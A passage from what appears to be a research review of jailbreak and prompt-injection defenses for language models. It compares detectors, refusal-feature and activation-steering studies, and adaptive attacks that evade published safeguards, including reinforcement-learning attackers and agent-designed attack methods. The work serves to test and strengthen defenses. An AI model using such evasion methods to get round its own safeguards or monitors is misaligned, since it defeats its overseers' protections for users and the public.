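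MTK, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, also trains without jailbreaks. At each layer of the model, it sorts its reference prompts by how close their activations are to the incoming prompt's, and records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank. This gives a list with one rank per layer. An anomaly detector, trained only on the lists for harmless prompts, flags unusual lists. The idea is that a jailbreak looks like a harmful request in some layers and a harmless one in others, whatever technique the attacker used.

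*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports an average AUC of 0.94 for MTK across ten attacks on Llama 2 7B. Its developers also modified GCG to evade each of five detectors. Against MTK, the modified attacks evaded detection and produced a harmful answer in 17% of attempts on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with averages of 60% and 88% against the other four detectors. This is good evidence that MTK is harder to evade by optimization. However, an attacker can't directly optimize the ranks MTK uses, so the developers had to optimize a substitute, and a better substitute might succeed more often. Tehabsim and colleagues' results for real users' prompts were also much less favorable.

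Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, go further and do not train anything. Their defense monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text as it writes a response. It uses the spread at the end of the prompt as a baseline. When attention stays more spread out than that, the defense multiplies what one layer adds to recent activations by a factor ω:

ω = 1 − βC, with a minimum of −1

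C is a running measure, between 0 and 1, of how far attention has exceeded the baseline, and β sets the strength of the response. The layer works almost normally when C is near zero, but its contribution shrinks as C grows and can reverse.

Across seven attack types, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 38.1% to 97.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 41.4% to 98.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.3% to 89.3% on Gemma 2 9B. Over-refusal fell on all three models. When the researchers removed the baseline on Llama, the defense still stopped 93.7% of attacks, but over-refusal rose from 1.4% to 77.8%.

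### Earlier experiments

These results are more encouraging than those from a few years ago. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced HarmBench and trained a model against GCG. The model was very robust to GCG and similar attacks, but improved less against dissimilar ones, such as PAIR. They concluded that developers might need to train against several different kinds of attack.

Also in 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that ordinary refusal training often failed when they reworded a harmful request in a simple way. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% when they allowed 20 rewordings of each request. Some of the increase came from the extra tries, but the researchers had expected safety training to cover such simple rewordings. Adding reworded examples to another model's training data fixed the problem for that particular rewording, but this was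 possible only after someone had discovered it.

Peng and colleagues proposed accepting this and responding quickly to each discovery. Even the altered attacks in their experiment used the same six strategies as the training examples. One strategy, for instance, fills the prompt with examples of bad behavior, and the altered version used more examples.

A language model generated 1,000 imitations of each strategy, and five defenses used them in different ways. One used text patterns that matched the imitations to block similar prompts. It was among the best defenses on the original strategies, cutting attack success more than fifteenfold after a single example of each. But on the altered versions, it lost much more of its effectiveness than the best defense, a retrained detector. A text pattern that matches an attack's wording can miss the same trick in different words. The two defenses had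 the same coverage, so coverage alone didn't determine how well they generalized.

Generating more imitations greatly improved the retrained detector, and refusals of real users' harmless prompts rose only slightly. However, the method requires someone to notice the first successful attack, and by then it may be too late if the model has dangerous knowledge.

### General skill, familiar attacks or weak ones

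AttentionSwitch's results barely changed with the choice of training families, which could have several explanations. Suppose the library's developer trains its chatbot only on blunt requests for the murderer's name, and the chatbot also refuses the copy-editor and stage-play tricks. It may have learned to protect endings whatever the story. Both tricks may instead state the request openly, which would make them more similar to the training examples than their names suggest. Or neither trick may have worked very well even before the training.

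Success rates against undefended models help to rule out the last explanation. The five optimization attacks other than GCG were fairly weak, and the undefended models already refused 75% of them. On Llama 3.1, two of these attacks, PEZ and UAT, were even less successful than the plain requests. For attacks this weak, a low success rate against the defended model is weak evidence that the defense works. But without a defense, PAIR succeeded 51% of the time and human-written jailbreaks 43%. Training on plain requests cut the success of both by 87% to 88%, about the same as for the weaker attacks. This suggests that the defense learned something general, at least about attacks of these kinds.

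Similarity between the attacks is harder to rule out. The three-family version was tested on six attack types absent from its training, and five of them search for effective strings by optimization, as GCG does. Most taxonomies would put those five in one family, so the six types provide evidence about roughly two families. Even if the defense had blocked both perfectly, and both were random draws from all new families, the coverage section's 95% upper bound on the share of new families that defeat the defense would be 78%. Optimization attacks also usually leave the harmful request readable and attach extra text to it, which may be why training on plain requests transferred so well. None of the nine types in the test hides the request in a code.

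Dang and colleagues did test attacks written in cipher. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B resisted none of these attacks without the defense and 97% to 100% of them with it. This is impressive for a method that requires no training, but the harmless test prompts were not in cipher, so the defense may have damaged the models' ability to read ciphers instead of helping them recognize harmful requests. Testing harmless prompts in the same ciphers would show which happened. Even without a defense, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B resisted 95% of the cipher attacks but only 13% of another type, AutoDAN, most likely because it couldn't decode the ciphers.

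*AttentionSwitch* also tested stronger attacks by running GCG and PAIR directly against the defense trained on plain requests, so the attacks could adjust to it. Their average success rate was 14.8%, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary versions and 40.8% without a defense. The defense therefore cut success by 64% instead of 87%. For DeepSeek, GCG's success rate rose from 7.2% to 28.5%. The ordinary test made the defense look more general than it was, even for attack types it handled well. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke one leading trained defense within hours of its release.

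The age of the models also affects these results. The five models in *AttentionSwitch* date from 2023 to early 2025, and most of the differences between training families came from the two weakest, DeepSeek and OpenChat. Many old attacks hardly work on newer models, so almost any defense will look robust and the choice of training families will appear not to matter. Dang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B resisted 94.57% of attacks without a defense and 95.57% with TERM. Without a defense, it resisted at least 96% of attacks in six of the seven types. The exception was ReNeLLM, whose success rate TERM lowered only from 31% to 28%. On the older Qwen2.5-7B, TERM had lowered it from 97% to 2%.

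## Whether different jailbreaks work by the same internal mechanism

The defense in *AttentionSwitch* may have transferred so well between jailbreak families because they have much the same effect inside the model, even though they look different to a person. If every jailbreak works by weakening the same internal signal, protecting that signal would also defend against families that nobody has listed. But if different families weaken different signals, each may need its own defense, and good results on the listed families would not reliably predict robustness to new ones.

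### Turning a jailbreak into a vector

A model's activations at one layer are a list of thousands of numbers. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) used these numbers to compute one vector for each class of jailbreak. They took a harmful request with and without the jailbreak and recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each version. They then subtracted the activations without the jailbreak from those with it, and averaged the differences over 282 requests.

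Suppose the layer in the library's chatbot had only two numbers. If a plain question about the murderer gives (8, 3) and the copy-editor version gives (2, 4), the difference is (−6, 1). Suppose the copy-editor differences also average (−6, 1), and the stage-play differences average (−5, 2). Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two such vectors, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Here it is 0.98, so the two tricks shift the activations in almost the same direction.

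The real vectors were less alike, with average similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 on four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak. These values are still high, since two random lists of thousands of numbers would usually have a similarity near 0. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian (which didn't jailbreak the models), were much less similar to the others.

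To test whether the similarity mattered, the researchers took jailbreaks that had worked, subtracted one class's vector from the activations at every token, and checked whether the model still gave a harmful answer. Most of the jailbreaks in each test came from other classes. Subtracting the vector for GCG, whose strings look like gibberish, stopped every jailbreak tested on three of the four models. The table shows the average percentage of jailbreaks that still worked.

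| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | Same, with the harmfulness part removed from the vector | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

The "harmfulness part" comes from another vector, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. On most models, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from this vector, which may mean that the jailbreaks made requests look less harmful. Removing the harmfulness part made the jailbreak vectors much less effective on three models but made almost no difference on MPT, so the jailbreaks there must share something else.

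These results show that one intervention can stop many kinds of jailbreak, but not that the jailbreaks all worked for the same reason. Subtracting a jailbreak vector partly amounts to adding the harmfulness vector, and Ball and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness vector can make a model refuse harmless questions. A strong enough push toward refusal might stop an attack regardless of why it worked. Similarly, if the library reminded its chatbot before every reply never to name a murderer, this might defeat both the copy editor and the stage play even if the two tricks exploited different weaknesses. On Qwen, the intervention stopped almost every jailbreak, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points.

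### Training a model to refuse without its main refusal signal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on a single direction in the activations. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2025), Yu, Do and colleagues call this direction the refusal feature and compute it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They tested GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks on three models. All four attacks moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. When the researchers reset the feature to its average level for undisguised harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. So all four seem to depend on this feature being low.

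Yu and colleagues then used the finding to build a defense. During some training steps, they removed the refusal feature while the model processed a harmful request, and trained the model to refuse anyway. This should make the model rely on other signs of harm as well. The training data contained plain harmful requests but none of the four attacks. The table compares the average success rate of those attacks after this training and after two other kinds of training.

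| Model | No added training | Ordinary refusal training | Training with general disturbances | Training without the refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 17% | 9% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 42% | 27% | 18% |
| Gemma 7B | 35% | 26% | 12% | 9% |

The new method did best on all three models, which is encouraging for attacks missing from the training data. But the method in the fourth column, which alters the model's representation of the input in whatever way makes the model most likely to comply, achieved most of the same improvement without targeting the refusal feature. The new method's success is therefore only weak evidence that this feature is what the attacks have in common. Its clearest practical advantage is that removing a known feature takes about a tenth of the computation the other method needs.

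Some GCG prompts still worked on the trained version of Llama. These prompts often made the model answer in another language or in slang, but the researchers had computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions. A defense based on one feature can therefore also have a coverage problem, because the feature depends on the texts researchers use to find it.

### Directions in models that read images

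*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that accept images as well as text. Adding a picture to a harmful request can make such a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. The researchers computed a "jailbreak direction" by subtracting the average activations for refused harmful requests from the average for answered ones. Their defense measures how far the picture moves the activations in this direction, and cancels that movement if it makes up a large enough share of the total change.

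They also computed a separate direction from each of five categories and tested it on the other four. Average attack success was always within 1.8 percentage points of the general direction's result. For example, the direction from requests about harming animals lowered average success on the other categories from 87.0% to 16.1%, compared with 14.3% for the general direction. However, the categories are hazards, such as violence and privacy violations, so the result doesn't show that the defense transfers between attack families.

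Another experiment is more relevant to new attack families. The researchers computed the general direction from ordinary pictures and tested it on images that attackers had rotated, mirrored, encoded or optimized, and on attacks that shuffle the text and image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the success rates of these attacks fell from 64–85% to 9–15%. But in the tests with rotated, mirrored and encoded images, the harmful request still appeared in plain text. When the text was harmless and only the picture conveyed the harmful request, the defense lowered success on the same model from 67% to 35% on one dataset and to 19% on another. On the other two models, success rates in these tests were 4–13%.

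### Attacks that affect different signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, present evidence that attacks differ more than these studies suggest. They measured a harmfulness signal at the last token of the request, and a refusal signal a few tokens later, just before the model starts to answer. Then they compared successful jailbreaks from three families:

- DAN, which gives the model a persona, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.
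- PAIR, which rewords the request, lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal high.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

PAIR is a problem for the idea that every jailbreak works by lowering a refusal signal. Yu and colleagues, however, found that PAIR weakened their refusal feature. They computed that feature from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, as Ball and colleagues did for their harmfulness vector. Both measures may therefore mix the two signals that Chua and colleagues separate, which may help explain the apparent disagreement.

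Their defense trains the model on plain harmful requests so that both signals rise together, before and during the answer. An attack that lowers only one should then fail. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47% → 6% | 75% → 14% |
| Persuasive rewording | 66% → 1% | 73% → 4% |
| Nested fiction | 25% → 1% | 64% → 1% |
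| CodeAttack | 35% → 29% | 42% → 34% |

The defense did worst against CodeAttack, the attack that left the weakest signals. Chua and colleagues explain that the training can only strengthen a signal the model already has. They suggest including coded attacks when computing the directions, but a developer can do that only after learning about the attack. Adding a second kind of safety training lowered CodeAttack's success rate to 6% on Llama and 19% on Qwen, so a model can learn to resist it. But on Qwen, the other three attacks then succeeded between 23% and 35% of the time.

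### Do the findings conflict?

Kirch and colleagues argue against a universal mechanism because their probes often failed on held-out jailbreak methods. The work they challenge includes an earlier version of the paper by Ball and colleagues. Both sets of results could still be right, because the studies tested different things.

The probes had to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks usually lowered the harmfulness signal, but the size of the drop didn't match how often each type succeeded. A jailbreak that used poems was among those that lowered the signal most, yet it succeeded only 33% of the time against Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for a role-play jailbreak called AIM. So even if every jailbreak lowers the same signal, a probe that relies on it could often mispredict which ones will succeed.

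The models also differed. Ball and colleagues worked mostly on older models that many jailbreaks defeated easily. On four of the five models that Kirch and colleagues used, the median method succeeded no more than 10% of the time. On the fifth, Ministral, it succeeded 26% of the time, and their probes transferred best on that model. A shared mechanism may therefore be easier to find in weakly protected models. But Ball and colleagues' vectors also transferred between jailbreaks on three better-protected Llama models, though they could test only two or three types there. Both studies included AIM and prefix injection, so the choice of attacks probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results.

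A probe only reads activations, while subtracting a vector changes them. Many jailbreaks could pass through the same late step, where the model either starts to refuse or doesn't. An intervention at that step could stop them all, even if a probe trained on one jailbreak couldn't recognize another. Kirch and colleagues did use their probes to change activations, and their best defense lowered compliance with harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8% on average. But they tested it only on plain requests, so the result doesn't show whether the defense transfers between attacks. They also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

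The evidence seems to best fit the idea that different jailbreaks interfere with the same late step in different ways. Guarding that step could protect against many unlisted attacks, provided the model still detects that the request is harmful. Coded requests are the most worrying exception, and the evidence on them is limited. Ball and colleagues left out two common encodings and multi-turn conversations. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), 19 of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, and most of the 28 come from experienced testers who were attacking deployed safeguards. The researchers chose these jailbreaks for breadth, so the proportion doesn't measure how common ciphers are, but it suggests that skilled attackers find them useful.

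A better test would apply both methods to the same models and attacks. Researchers could leave out one family of attacks, such as ciphers, when computing the vector and training the probe, then test both on that family and on harmless requests disguised the same way.

### Attacks designed to avoid a shared feature

Even if every current attack weakened the same signal, future attacks might not. Most of the attackers in these studies had no reason to avoid weakening it, because no defense protected it.

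Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions other than the usual one that affect refusal, and found several. They required each new direction to be independent of the earlier ones, meaning that removing either direction left the strength of the other unchanged. Prompts optimized to suppress one of these independent directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A defense that guards only the usual direction could therefore leave others exposed. But the experiment didn't prevent the prompts from weakening the usual direction too, so it doesn't prove that an attack can succeed while leaving that direction alone.

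A jailbreak detector called JBShield provides a more direct test. It flags a prompt only if two internal signals are both high, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaks. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed attacks to evade it, which succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against Llama 3 8B. The attacks got harmful answers while keeping the harmfulness signal below the detector's threshold, so a signal that works well against existing attacks can fail once attackers target it.

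Derya and Sunar then built a detector that tracks the usual refusal direction across several layers and tokens, and flags patterns unlike those of ordinary harmless or harmful requests. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They think this is because suppressing refusal conflicts with keeping the whole pattern normal, and an attacker has to do both. Monitoring more numbers isn't enough by itself, since Bailey and colleagues had already evaded detectors that used thousands.

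Wei and colleagues also attacked their own defense, using an image patch optimized with full knowledge of how the defense worked. The best of three versions succeeded on 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for a patch made without that knowledge. This is a good result for the defense, but they tried only one kind of attack on one model. In both studies, the same people designed the defense and the attacks on it, and an outside attacker might find a method they hadn't considered.

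## Published defenses re-tested by attackers who adapt

Long before Derya and Sunar evaded JBShield, researchers who study image classifiers had seen many defenses against adversarial examples fail under adaptive attacks. Adversarial examples are images changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors for such images, all proposed within about a year, and got past all ten by searching for images that fooled the classifier and the detector at once. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

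*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine newer defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Automated attacks use gradients to find which small changes to an image help them succeed. These defenses made the gradients useless to attackers without removing the underlying weakness. The paper argues that anyone who proposes a defense should also test the finished version with an adaptive attack.

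By 2020, developers commonly ran adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen of those defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that people have to tailor each attack to its defense. For an image defense called SABRE, correcting one line of code in the evaluation was enough to raise the attack success rate from 11% to 100% (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024).

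These attacks still made small changes to images, so a taxonomy might well have placed them in families that the developers had already tested.

### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a similar study on language models. They chose twelve defenses of four kinds:

- Added instructions: Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimized against known attacks.
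- Training: Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert its internal activations away from harmful content. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore instructions planted in documents.
- Detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Secret checks: Data Sentinel tests whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs an agent a second time on a different task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions as before.

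All of the attacks repeat the same steps of proposing a prompt, scoring the result and improving on the best attempts. In one version, a language model makes five attempts in a row and reads the response and score after each. It does this 32 times per request, and reinforcement learning then favors whatever scored best. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising attempts from a growing pool, with up to 800 queries to the target. A third version is gradient-based, and in a fourth, people write the prompts.

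Nasr and colleagues distinguished three levels of attacker access: the model's parameters and activations, its answers with their probabilities, or only its answers. They generally assumed that attackers knew how the defense worked and had plenty of computing power. They gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defense's paper. For every defense, they picked the attack they expected to work best, and they checked the successes by hand because attacks can also fool an automated judge.

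### Results on jailbreaks

The study tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks. It tested the other ten defenses against prompt injection, so it provides much less direct evidence about jailbreaks than readers might infer from its headline number.

RPO is a small test of whether covering known attacks in training helps against new ones, because its developers optimized the text it adds to prompts to resist a mixture of earlier attacks. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time.

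Other published success rates against Circuit Breakers range from about 2% to 100%. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used a model that generates large numbers of GCG-style strings, and broke the defense on 10 of 520 requests. The developers of Circuit Breakers also tested an attack that alters the numbers representing the input inside the model, instead of the text, and reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on two models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised both rates to 100% by making three simple changes to that attack. An attacker needs the model's parameters for this, so it matters mainly for models that anyone can download.

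Even the ranking of two defenses can depend on an attack's settings. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) tested Circuit Breakers and another defense, RepBend, against this kind of internal attack. With one configuration, the attack succeeded 2% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 20% against RepBend, but with another, the rates were 12% and 2%.

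*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* re-tested seven jailbreak safeguards on Vicuna 7B, an old and weakly protected model, using attacks adapted to each one. Without a safeguard, genetic search attacks succeeded 74% of the time. Apart from the detector that let through only 3%, just one safeguard clearly helped. It combines the responses to several altered copies of the prompt, and it cut the success rate to 65%. One of the other five, a probe that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93, blocked none of the attack prompts.

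### Results on prompt injection

Nasr and colleagues tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, using four models. MetaSecAlign counts as one of the four because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with defensive training. Each table cell gives the success rate of a single fixed attack template, then that of the adaptive search.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
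|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
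| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The two remaining defenses, StruQ and Data Sentinel, had their own benchmarks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it caught almost every attack, but the attacker could make the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

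The search worked better with information about the defense, but it often succeeded without any. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, it succeeded 76% of the time with no information and 95% with a full description.

### How well the static scores predicted the adaptive ones

Static scores give someone choosing a defense little basis for ranking the options, because most scores in the original papers were close to zero. Twelve of the 32 cells in the table also have a static score of exactly 0%, and their adaptive rates range from 47% to 89%.

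The static scores gave some information about the adaptive results. The adaptive rate averaged 69% for cells with a static score of 0%, 89% for those with 1–6% and 95% for those with 15% or more. However, eight of the twelve zeros belong to GPT-5 Mini, so this pattern largely reflects differences between models. Among the seven added defenses, Kendall's τ between the static and adaptive rankings is 0.62 on Gemini, 0.10 on Llama and 0.22 on MetaSecAlign, while GPT-5 Mini has no static ranking to compare. With only seven defenses, even 0.62 could be due to chance.

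PIGuard did well on both tests. It had the lowest or joint-lowest static score on all four models and the lowest adaptive score on three of them. But with PIGuard, Gemini completed 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 74%, so some of the defense's robustness probably came from blocking too much.

An attack success rate of 0% can also mean that a model uses its tools too poorly to carry out an attack. *DefenseComposer* (2026) measured a 0% rate against an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. This doesn't explain GPT-5 Mini's 0% scores, because GPT-5 Mini completed 72% of its ordinary tasks.

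All of these static scores come from a single template, so we can learn little from them about how the defenses would do on a test that covers many families. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who helped create StruQ and MetaSecAlign, accept that existing training defenses are highly vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In *SecOPD* (2026), they worked with Peng, Lian and colleagues to compare three ways of training Qwen3.6-27B to resist prompt injection. The first row of the table gives results from a slightly broader static test, which counts a success if any of six attacks works. The second row uses attacks adapted to the model's input format, and the third uses an attacker model trained separately against each defense, with ten tries per task.

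| Attack | No added training | MetaSecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six static attacks | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| Format-adapted attacks | 99.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Trained attacker | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| AgentDojo, static | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

The four versions ranked in the same order under the six static attacks as under the trained attacker. This is mildly encouraging, although four versions of one model are a very small sample. But the static-attack scores were a poor guide to actual risk. MetaSecAlign seemed to stop about 71% of attacks, or 94.5% of the format-adapted ones, yet the trained attacker almost always got through. GRPO also ranked ahead of SecOPD on the AgentDojo template, but behind it against the trained attacker.

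Peng, Lian and colleagues trained all three defenses on the same 19,000 examples, mostly simple injections, but used different training methods. MetaSecAlign and GRPO score each response as a whole. In SecOPD, the original model is given a clean copy of the input and scores every token of the response, so training can discourage the part that follows the injected instruction and keep the rest. As in *AttentionSwitch*, the choice of method apparently mattered a great deal even without a longer list of attacks.

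SecOPD's 4.7% on AgentDojo should be treated more cautiously than its 9.0% against the trained attacker, because the 4.7% comes from a static attack, the kind of test on which MetaSecAlign also looked safe. The developers acknowledge that stronger attacks may break their defense, and they don't intend it to stop jailbreaks.

Varied training may also help. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trained a defense on many successful rewordings of attacks and tested it against six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. The most effective of the six succeeded 7.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Successful attacks on the Qwen version took a median of 19 rounds, compared with 11 against MetaSecAlign. The paper credits the broader training, but it has no version trained by the same method on fewer rewordings, so it is unclear how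 much the variety contributed.

### An adaptive test can also be too weak

The trained attacker in the *SecOPD* study comes from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to teach a small model that saw only the target's responses to write injections. Early in training, almost every attempt against a strong defense fails, and the attacker tends to settle on the few phrasings that worked. The researchers therefore rewarded variety while successes were rare and gave those successes more weight.

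On average across 13 benchmarks, static attacks succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign 4% to 7% of the time, and three search methods succeeded 11% to 21% of the time. The new attacker succeeded 87% of the time on a single try and always within ten. A developer who had tested only the static attacks and search methods could have truthfully reported that the defense resisted most adaptive attacks. The new attacker had trained on only 100 examples from one of the benchmarks, so its training transferred to the other twelve.

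Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defenses on a single model. None of them resisted the attack while keeping ordinary performance high. The most resistant ones tended to block harmless text as well.

Using stronger attacks doesn't fix every evaluation error. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a guardrail's measured benefit was significant in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text the evaluation gave the guardrail to read. The attacks were the same both times, so stronger ones wouldn't have revealed the problem.

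### What people found that the search missed

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an AgentDojo agent would read while carrying out a user's task, and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again. They defeated all 40 challenges, which covered several defenses and models. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

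The researchers could compare people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the search had one run per scenario and up to several hundred people tried each one. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results also varied a lot between runs, so repeating it would probably narrow the gap.

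However, the collective result is the relevant one for predicting the worst case, because anyone can attack a public chatbot and successful prompts can spread. With the automated search alone, nearly a third of these scenarios would have seemed safe.

### New families or stronger attacks from old ones

Nasr and colleagues' observations suggest that these defenses failed against familiar kinds of attack, so the results are not proof that defenses fail against unfamiliar ones. For the three defenses based on added instructions, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defense and those that worked without it. The automated search tried codes, other languages, unusual formats and various disguises, and the researchers, at a glance, noticed no completely new strategy. One successful attack on RPO presented the request as part of a spy thriller, which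 would count as role-play in any of the taxonomies that include that category.

In the library example, suppose the developer tests forty copy-editor messages and the chatbot refuses them all. An attacker then rewrites a copy-editor message a hundred times, using each refusal to improve the next version, and finally gets the murderer's name. The successful message is still role-play, a family for which the developer had measured a 0% attack success rate. A benchmark could include every family in its taxonomy and still miss this attack, because it samples only a few weak examples of each.

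Nobody seems to have counted how many of the successful attacks came from new families. The "at a glance" remark is only an informal judgment, and it covers the automated search but not the prompts that people wrote. A proper count would require sorting the successful prompts by a taxonomy fixed in advance, then checking which families each defense's developers had already used. The result would depend on the taxonomy, as it did for GCG. For instance, many attacks on the trained defenses impersonated system messages, which might be classed as a new family under one taxonomy and as a variety of role-play under another.

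Some of the attacks were also specific to one defense. Given a full description of MELON, the search found attacks that behaved differently in MELON's two runs. There was little reason to write such an attack before MELON existed, so a list of known attacks would probably not include one. The wording of these attacks still resembled ordinary injections, so adaptation can produce an attack that is new to a defense but would not count as a new family in most taxonomies.

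Circuit Breakers partly contradicts the idea that enough effort with a familiar kind of attack will always break a defense. Large numbers of GCG-style strings broke it on only 2% of requests, while reinforcement learning on ordinary text broke it every time. But the generator that produced the strings didn't adapt to the defense as the reinforcement learning did, and the tests used different requests and possibly different models, so we can't tell whether the kind of attack or the adaptation made the difference.

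*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) helps separate the effects of adaptation and novelty. It tests a guard for AI agents by running the same attack generator with and without the guard, keeping the attack families, settings, sample size and three rounds of refinement fixed. The generator adapts to the guard but can't switch to a new family. In the most difficult of six families, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 53.3% to 43.3%. In another, it reduced the rate from 43.3% to 8.3%. An overall average would hide this difference, which shows that a guard can remain weak against a family its developers know about. Adding a family the developers hadn't seen, at the same budget, would show how much novelty matters on top of adaptation.

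### Attacks written by AI agents

AI agents have also begun to design attack algorithms, mostly by improving old ones. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published methods that use access to a model's parameters to search for attack strings. The agents repeatedly proposed a new method, ran it and studied the result. They developed one set of methods on three small models, using random strings of text as targets, with no mention of prompt injection. The best of these methods succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign on 100% of 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automated tuning.

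Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. Completely new ideas were rare, and the agents did much worse when they started with only GCG instead of the full library. As in the earlier re-tests, large improvements were possible within a single family. But the task favored this outcome, because the agents could only improve one kind of search. An agent free to choose any approach might find a different kind of attack.

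Automated attackers now break many defenses with little or no help, although Tramèr and colleagues reasonably concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated. *Claudini* therefore proposes automated attack research as a minimum requirement for testing a defense.

### Effort, fairness and casual attackers

One reply to these studies is that almost any defense will fail against an attacker with unlimited resources. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes whether an attack is possible from whether it is feasible, and argues for measuring the computation that each kind of attack needs. Nasr and colleagues explicitly chose to study whether attacks are possible. They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

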